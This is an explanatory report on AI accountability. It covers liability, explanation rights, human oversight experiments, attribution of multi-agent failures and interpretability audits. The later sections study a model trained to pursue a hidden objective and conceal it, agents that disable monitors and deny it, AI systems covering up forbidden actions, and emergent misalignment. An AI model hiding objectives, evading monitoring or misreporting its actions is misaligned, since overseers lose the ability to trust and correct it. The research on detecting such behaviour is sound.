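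The AI Act makes this problem worse in one respect. Article 86 requires a deployer to explain the decision, but Article 26 requires it to keep only the logs under its control. An employer whose vendor holds all the logs could therefore comply with Article 26 and be unable to comply with Article 86. The Act will require some suppliers of AI components to agree in writing to give providers the information they need, but a deployer must mostly secure such access through its own contract with the vendor. A shop with ten employees has little power to bargain with a large AI company over access to logs.

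Some deployers also don't realise they have a duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant to such firms, describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The consultant repeatedly finds firms that can't show how they use, monitor and log each system.

Product liability law works better than the right to an explanation when different parties hold the evidence. Marta can recover her money from the manufacturer even if the supplier holds the decisive log, because a court can presume what she can't prove. But a court can't presume an explanation, so if the employer can't find out why the software rejected April, she won't find out either, though the court can order the employer to decide again or to pay her.

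### Weapons that people cannot explain

Compensation is a poor remedy for an attack on the wrong building, so proposals for autonomous weapons put more weight on understanding a system before anyone uses it. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only with limits on their targets, the area, duration and scale of their use, and the situations in which forces use them. People would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

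The Red Cross thus treats explanation as a condition for using a weapon at all, and limits as a way to control the weapons that meet that condition. But the condition is that users can explain the weapon's effects, and a commander could know those without knowing how its software selects a target. People could disagree about whether that is "sufficient". A strict reading would exclude most weapons that rely on large learned models, while a lenient one might require little more than thorough testing.

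The laws of war separate a state's liability from an individual's guilt. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a conflict and may owe compensation when they break the rules. Convicting a commander of a war crime at the International Criminal Court normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. If an autonomous weapon unlawfully hit a hospital and nobody could establish what the commander had known about the weapon's flaws, the state could be liable even though no individual could be convicted.

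Governments have found it easier to agree on limits for autonomous weapons than on requirements to explain what the weapons do. In 2023 a group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operation. States then asked the group to work out the elements of an international instrument and report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The mandate did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Even full agreement on the elements would have left states to negotiate a treaty, and any one of them could have blocked a decision.

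### Reports and liability in the United States

American law on the most advanced models relies heavily on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to identify a cause. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

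Developers can meet most of these duties by reconstructing events, but one kind of incident in the Californian law is an exception. Developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Logs can show that an agent switched off a monitor and then denied it, but they may not show whether the agent was deceiving the developer or was mistaken about its own earlier actions. The developer needs at least a rough explanation of the model's behaviour to decide whether the law requires a report.

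Congress has considered going further. As of 4 December 2026, members had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

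The draft therefore combines both kinds of control. If an agent broke into someone's server, the server's owner could claim against the developer even if the developer had not intended the attack. The evaluators could see evidence that the owner could never obtain. How much they learned would depend on what the developer had recorded and whether they were free to look for problems it had not reported.

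### Compensation, blame, appeal and prevention

To compensate Marta, a court needs only a rule for who pays when the evidence doesn't show what went wrong. There is a good argument for choosing the company that made the product, earned money from it and could have tested it.

Blaming an individual fairly requires at least a reconstruction of what happened, as it did with the drunk driver. An engineer who saw the controller boil a tank during testing and said nothing would be to blame even if nobody ever discovered why the model overheats water. But if the test records no longer exist, it would be unfair to blame her on a guess, although the company may still have to pay Marta.

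An appeal can sometimes succeed without an explanation, because a person can decide the case afresh. A clerk who looks at the kettle receipt and counts 17 days doesn't need to know how the agent got the wrong answer, because the clerk and the customer both know the rule. CK had no such rule to appeal to, so she couldn't tell whether to correct her address, supply proof of income or object that the agency had used her age. Her right to contest the decision was of little use until someone told her what had counted against her.

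Some lawyers and economists would dispute that prevention requires an explanation. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in 1980 how strict liability can lead companies to take precautions without any regulator telling them which ones, because they bear the cost of the harm. Suppose the manufacturer has sold 50,000 controllers, and each year one in 5,000 causes a flood like Marta's. It can expect to pay

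10 × €18,000 = €180,000 a year.

A switch that cuts the power at 70 degrees would cost €2 per controller, or €100,000 in all. The manufacturer would save money within a year by fitting it, even if its engineers never discovered why the model overheats water.

The argument is sound for harms like this one, where a simple limit stops the damage and victims claim what they have lost. It weakens when most victims don't claim. If only one in five did, the manufacturer would expect to pay €36,000 a year, and the switch would take nearly three years to pay for itself. Most customers who wrongly lose $40 won't sue. The argument also weakens for catastrophes that cost more than a company owns. The company can't pay for the full damage, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent it.

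Even in the favourable case, the manufacturer had to learn from records or a plumber that the tanks were boiling before it could choose the right switch. Where no simple limit is available, a manufacturer or provider also needs to know why the system failed. Suppose the ambulance software ranked the chest pain call low because the caller had a strong accent. If the provider then sent every call about chest pain to a human dispatcher, that would not protect callers with the same accent who were reporting a stroke.

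## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Across many experiments, explanations have on the whole made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. They seem to help more when people can check the reasons against something else. These results matter for oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to notice when it goes wrong, and much of the practical case for explanation rests on the assumption that they will notice more errors if they can see the system's reasons.

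### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on reading radar screens. An overseer scores a hit when she flags a wrong decision and a false alarm when she flags a correct one. Anyone can get more hits by flagging more decisions. The theory therefore separates her response bias, which is how readily she flags, from her sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong decisions from correct ones. A common measure of sensitivity is

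d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of wrong decisions she flags, F is the share of correct decisions she flags, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who flags at random scores zero.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. One overseer sees only the decisions, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
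|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions flagged (H) | 60% | 75% |
| Share of correct decisions flagged (F) | 10% | 15% |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Correct decisions flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 147 |
| Total flags | 110 | 162 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.71 |

The overseer with explanations is slightly better at telling errors from correct decisions, but she also flags decisions more readily. If the overseer without explanations had flagged more readily, until she also flagged 15 percent of correct decisions, she would have caught about 14 errors. So only about one of the three extra errors caught with explanations comes from a better ability to tell errors from correct decisions.

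Which overseer has more control depends on what happens to the flags. If a colleague checks every flag and always gets the answer right, explanations reduce the remaining errors from eight to five but require 52 more checks. The extra checks are well worth it for emergency calls, but for $40 refunds they lose money if each costs more than about $2.30. If the colleague has time for only 110 checks and picks flags at random, the second overseer's flags lead to about 10 corrections, fewer than the first overseer's 12. If both overseers simply reverse every decision they flag, the first leaves 106 wrong decisions and the second 152, compared with 20 for the software alone.

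Explanations are only one influence on what an overseer notices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people may miss relevant cues because the interface is badly designed or because they have too little time or training.

### Apartments, beer reviews and law school questions

Understanding a model does not necessarily help people spot its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula that produced the predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

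People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output, an ability that control by prediction requires. Yet they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight facts. The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this in the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

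The people who saw the formula probably had too much to read. In a later experiment, some participants also saw a short note that pointed out that the apartment was unusual but didn't explain how the model worked. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment that had them estimate every price before they saw the model.

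*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes another experiment in which people failed to correct large errors. Participants could adjust recommended estimates, but they were less likely to adjust those with larger errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. This weakens the case for relying on human overseers to stop the worst errors.

In many early studies that seemed to favour explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it improved their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also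 saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when human experts wrote them. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly changed people's response bias, leading them to flag less, whereas the overseer in the worked example flagged more.

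Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a similar result in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

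### Explanations from language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The overall pattern is similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). But this time, the gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

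A gain over people working alone may not mean that explanations help people catch errors, because it can come from agreeing more often with a better system. Suppose a person is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the AI in 90. If an explanation persuades her to accept every answer, her score rises to 90, but she catches none of the AI's 10 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe this analysis as exploratory. Studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and they did not correct the analysis for multiple comparisons.

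Some recent experiments are more encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which people who saw explanations relied on wrong answers no more than people who saw none. Participants could also see evidence for and against each claim, and they often used it to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more.

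Help that improves people's individual answers may teach them little about when a system fails. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who saw only a translation answered 65 percent of questions correctly. Adding a transcript of the original speech raised this to 68 percent, and marking likely errors in the translation raised it to 70 percent. But the people who saw marked errors ended with the lowest total scores, averaging 39, compared with 47 for people who had no extra help. The study concludes that marking errors doesn't necessarily give people a sound idea of how the system behaves.

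### Overseeing an agent's work

Someone who oversees an AI agent often has to judge dozens of actions, and many agents display a running account of what they did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use such accounts, in three studies of 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed.

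In the second study, participants saw a summary of an agent's finished work and judged whether its answer was correct. They recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. But participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

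For the third study, the researchers linked a similar checklist to the agent's full record. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with this design and 73 percent with the ordinary record (g = 0.18), a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, and the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the checklist, they caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it suggests that a firm should not judge its oversight by how confident its overseers feel.

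Programmers show the same overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. In one task, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

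In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but only 35 cases yielded evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but did not realise what it meant. The experiment did not compare different explanations, but it shows where a good one might help. For example, someone who suspects that the code mishandles refunds can enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance is zero.

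### Overseers of public decisions

Professionals also defer to AI too readily. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them it came from either a person or an AI system. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective mark if they thought the score came from AI rather than a person. When it was too lenient, the source made no difference. More than half of the effect came from teachers who saw a harsh AI score as a sign of ability and responsibility.

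In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult questions about food benefit rules to 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for those benefits. Caseworkers without help got 49 percent right, while those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96 percent of the time got 76 percent right. On questions that caseworkers usually found easy, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, they got only 65 percent right even when every suggestion was correct, because they rejected so many of the suggestions. An explanation that only made caseworkers trust the chatbot more would lead them to accept more correct suggestions, but also more wrong ones.

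For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of real discussions in which caseworkers talked about families. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and to particular risk factors. These objections may show the kind of understanding an overseer needs, or they may be a convenient argument against any score a caseworker dislikes. It is hard to tell which from the discussions alone.

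Such tools can still do a lot of good. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave some workers access to an algorithm when they decided which reports of mistreatment to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29 percent. Workers also looked more closely at the other information that the algorithm emphasised, so part of the benefit may have come from directing their attention, as the note about the unusual apartment did. The experiment measured the effect of having the tool but did not test whether explaining the scores would have helped further.

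### When a reason helps

Explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy because the reason given for a wrong answer can sound as good as the reason for a right one. Reading the reason is also easier than checking the answer, and people tend to trust an answer more simply because it comes with a reason. One participant in the agent studies accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

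*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help people predict what a model would do with other inputs from explanations that help them judge whether an answer is correct. The apartment formula helped people predict what the model would do but didn't help them judge whether its answers were correct. The paper also cites Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer.

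A reason that a shop clerk can verify can help her catch an AI agent's mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a kettle. If its only reason is that the refund period has ended, she has to redo the work to find the mistake. But if the reason is that the customer placed the order on 11 March, she can see on the receipt that the date was 3 November and correct the refusal in seconds. This works even if the stated reason isn't how the agent reached its decision, because she is checking whether the refusal is correct, not how the agent made it.

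Time and skill probably matter too. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so these figures don't show that longer reviews would catch more defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Firms might therefore get better oversight by hiring for skill in the work being checked rather than experience with AI tools.

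Some aids improve decisions without any explanation. Showing Bansal's participants the AI's confidence improved their decisions as much as explaining its answers did. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes systems that give a person a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. For some tasks, people decide more accurately when they have to choose from the list, so this form of control works by limiting the overseer's options.

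### Single decisions and later investigations

Errors are much more common in most of these experiments than in a well-run service. Half of the answers in the third agent study were wrong. If half of the 1,000 decisions in the worked example were wrong, 83 percent of the flags from the overseer with explanations would be justified, instead of 9 percent. People may also watch less closely when errors are rare. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The second group had six people, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, an overseer who meets one error in 50 decisions will do worse than these experiments suggest.

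The experiments also measure accuracy far more often than responsibility. A clerk who sees the agent's reasons may catch no more errors but still be better able to tell a customer why she was refused. But a manager may get much of the understanding that the tracing condition requires by testing the staff who oversee the agent, without an explanation of any single decision.

Finally, nearly all of these studies have people accept or reject one piece of work at a time, and few have them investigate a failure afterwards. A clerk who reviews refusals this way may correct several without noticing that they share a cause. An explanation that doesn't make individual clerks more accurate could therefore still be useful if it let an engineer repair the agent. For that, it would have to identify the true cause, whereas a clerk can use any reason she can check.

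## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure

An engineer who wants to repair an AI agent usually tries to find the cause of its failure. She can look in the record of the run, the model's internal computations, or its training data. She can test any likely cause by checking whether it predicts new failures and whether acting on it stops them. The finding that the shop's agent reads dates month first does well on this test, because it predicts which orders the agent will get wrong, and correcting the date setting should end the errors.

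### The step that decided the outcome

When several agents work on a task together, one agent's mistake may become visible only many steps later, in another's work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In symbols, let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the run as it would have gone if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The mistake (*i*, *t*) is decisive if

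Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest *t* counts as the cause.

Suppose the shop divides its refund work among three agents, and the woman with the kettle complains on 20 November:

1. The support agent asks when she placed the order.
2. The records agent reads 03/11 and reports 11 March.
3. The policy agent reports that the refund period is 30 days.
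4. The support agent calculates that 254 days have passed and refuses the refund.

If the records agent had reported 3 November, the support agent would have counted 17 days and paid. The decisive error is therefore at step 2. The customer sees only the refusal at step 4, which was correct given what the other agents had reported.

The definition fails when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose the policy agent also opened an outdated policy at step 3 and reported a refund period of 14 days. Correcting only the date still leads to a refusal, because 17 days is more than 14, and so does correcting only the policy, because 254 days is more than 30. So neither error counts as decisive, although the shop needs to fix both. Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution, κ, has the same weakness. If different vendors supplied the two faulty agents, each vendor's κ would be zero.

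An investigator could instead look for the smallest set of mistakes that, if corrected together, would make the run succeed. But a run with 10 mistakes has 1,023 possible sets, and she may not know in advance which steps were mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean that all later mistakes disappear too. On that reading, the misread date is decisive again, because correcting it also leads to the right policy at step 3. But the first mistake in almost any failed run would then count as decisive, even a harmless one that another agent soon corrected.

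Choosing the earliest error can also hide a failed safeguard. Suppose a fourth agent should have checked the order date against the receipt but didn't. The check would have saved the refund, so skipping it was also decisive, but the rule selects only the misread date. The shop might prevent more failures by repairing the check, because it could also catch other errors. Knight Capital missed a similar chance after its loss in 2011.

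### How often AI systems find the right step

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models could find decisive errors in Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The best method for naming the responsible agent, which gave a model the whole transcript at once, was right 53.5 percent of the time. The best method for naming the responsible step, which had the model go through the transcript one step at a time, was right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest transcripts, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in naming the step was close to zero.

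Even so, for a hand-designed system of agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A firm could use this result to decide which agent to repair first. But it wouldn't help a customer who wants to know what went wrong in her own case, or a manager deciding whom to hold responsible for it.

Results had improved a good deal by late 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier steps, marks steps that look wrong, and follows their effects through the run. On Who&When, its best version correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3 percent of runs and the step responsible in 52.7 percent. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It overlooked *Demon Slayer* in one of them, so the final answer was five instead of six.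 The method correctly traced the failure to the step that compared the lists, rather than the earlier step that retrieved them or the later one that gave the answer.

Deng and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that finding the step helps to prevent failures. When they added the method's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into lessons for an agent, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than without them. This partly meets the second half of the test, although it shows that the diagnoses were useful on average, not that each was true.

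In this method, a model reads the transcript and judges whether correcting a step would have led to success, without rerunning the task. Other researchers replay runs with a step changed, which is closer to the definition of a decisive error. Replays are hard to interpret, though, because an agent may act differently each time. If the unchanged run succeeds in 3 of 10 replays and the corrected run in 9 of 10, the correction clearly helps, but nobody can say that it would have made the original run succeed.

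### Disagreement about what went wrong

Scores like these rest on the assumption that each failure has one correct diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might see nothing wrong with it.

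In and colleagues argue that earlier tests made AI models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled several diagnoses from a model, these covered much of the range that experts gave. Their criticism of the scoring is fair, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign. Replaying a run could show whether a web search would have worked, but not whether the agent should have tried one first. People need a standard for how the agent should behave to decide that, preferably one written before the failure, like the agenda that Baum and colleagues propose.

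Some failures are not caused by any agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason, and an investigator who always names an agent would be wrong about all 12.

### Errors that researchers planted

Labelling natural failures takes so long that researchers often plant errors instead. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the error in up to 80.3 percent of the runs they tested from this benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because AI systems already found nearly all the errors in them.

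These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work on real failures. Researchers plant only one error in each run, so the problem of two independent errors rarely arises. Planting an error can also leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time, so it can't compare a step with what happened earlier. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, and in about 95 percent of the runs of another agent.

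In the text games, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error because of how the researchers had restarted the run. Models trained on these runs learned to rely on this pattern and found at least 99.7 percent of the errors. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training, which had scored below 60 percent, lost at most 9 points. A firm that chose an investigator by its benchmark score would have chosen a model that relied on where the reasoning stopped.

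On a different benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, a trained detector found 77.8 percent of planted errors but 30.9 percent of natural ones. Differences in the tasks may explain part of this gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of tasks. When Xu and Gao looked only at agents using tools, the gap shrank from about 47 points to 8.5, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model with no training on these labels, did slightly better on natural errors than on planted ones. So planted errors seem easier to find mainly for systems that have learned to recognize them.

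### A model with a hidden objective

A correct diagnosis of a run may show only that the records agent misread a date at step 2. To learn why, and which other dates it will misread, an engineer may have to examine the model's internal computations. Interpretability is the study of methods that use these computations to explain a model's behaviour. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these activations into features, which are patterns that ideally each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as dates or rhymes.

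Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, built a model with a known flaw to test whether such tools help people discover a hidden cause. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, some harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and others harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

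The model also began to act on the five biases that this later training had left out. Someone could have predicted these five from an explanation that identified the model's underlying objective, which was to do whatever reward models were said to favour, but not from one that only listed the 47 habits it had learned.

Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, much like an ordinary customer, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit hidden information.

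With only four teams, the result is suggestive at best. The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, which the fourth lacked, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. In later work, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Most businesses that use AI, including the shop, have no more access than the team that failed.

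### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic, which ran these experiments, has since had AI agents investigate the same flawed model. In 2025 its agent identified the model's objective in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but not with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly by helping the agents search for documents that revealed the objective.

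Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by having a model describe activations in ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which favors texts that include what the activation contains. In the versions they tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

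According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent with this tool and no training data discovered the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the tool it succeeded in fewer than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. If each attempt had a 12 percent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with probability

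1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

The attempts are probably not independent, because the same agent tends to look in the same places. Somebody would also have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

The agents' successes were also of limited use for prediction. The tool helped them identify the model's objective but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. Someone who knows that a model exploits the biases of reward models must still find out which biases it has learned about before predicting a specific behaviour, such as putting chocolate in an omelette.

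An auditor's expectations can matter as much as the tools. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with more data seem to have assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

Other tools have similar limits. Anthropic has trained models called activation oracles to answer questions about activations, and tested them on tasks such as uncovering misalignment that researchers had added by further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own versions by about 10 percent. A question also gives the oracle a cue it can use to invent a plausible answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden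 behaviours by comparing a model's individual neurons before and after further training. This comparison requires a copy of the earlier version, which a customer may not have.

### Tracing natural failures to features and circuits

Interpretability has also helped to explain some failures that nobody planted. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. Text descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

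Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of the training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted the examples before anyone had observed them. The evidence would have been better if they had also removed the examples, retrained the model and found that the switching had stopped.

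In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Someone reading only the transcript might suspect carelessness or deceit. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and later relied on its own answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by circuit tracing. The method appeared in March 2025 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which describes it as tracing the "step-by-step" computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. Researchers identify the active features and estimate how strongly each one affects the others and the final answer. Here, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the calculator ran, outweighed a feature for the calculator's 92. If the explanation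 is right, the model should accept a rigged result more readily when the sum is too hard for it to do without the calculator. Researchers could test this without looking inside the model again.

Circuit tracing often fails to give a clear answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state before naming its capital, but a question about state capitals is much simpler than a long run by an agent.

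The text descriptions are easier to read but sometimes false. One wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" among the contents of a prompt about a rabbit. An investigator can catch an error like that by rereading the prompt, but she can't check a claim about the model's reasoning so easily. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. The descriptions also take a lot of computation, since the tool generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

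Perhaps the most complete example comes from OpenAI. Researchers had found that training a model narrowly on bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) traced this to a few features, including one that was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening that feature made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Its activity also helped predict which models would misbehave. This explanation does well on both halves of the test, although the researchers had caused the failure themselves and knew which training examples to suspect.

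The leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work. It now concentrates more on catching particular unwanted behaviours as they happen and finding their causes. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people need to know why. Another is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so transcripts give investigators less to read. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

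This counts against the strictest reading of the tracing condition, since even these specialists no longer make it their main goal to know a large model's complete inner logic. Requiring an investigation of particular failures is more realistic, but even a model's developer can't be sure the investigation will succeed.

### Searching the training data

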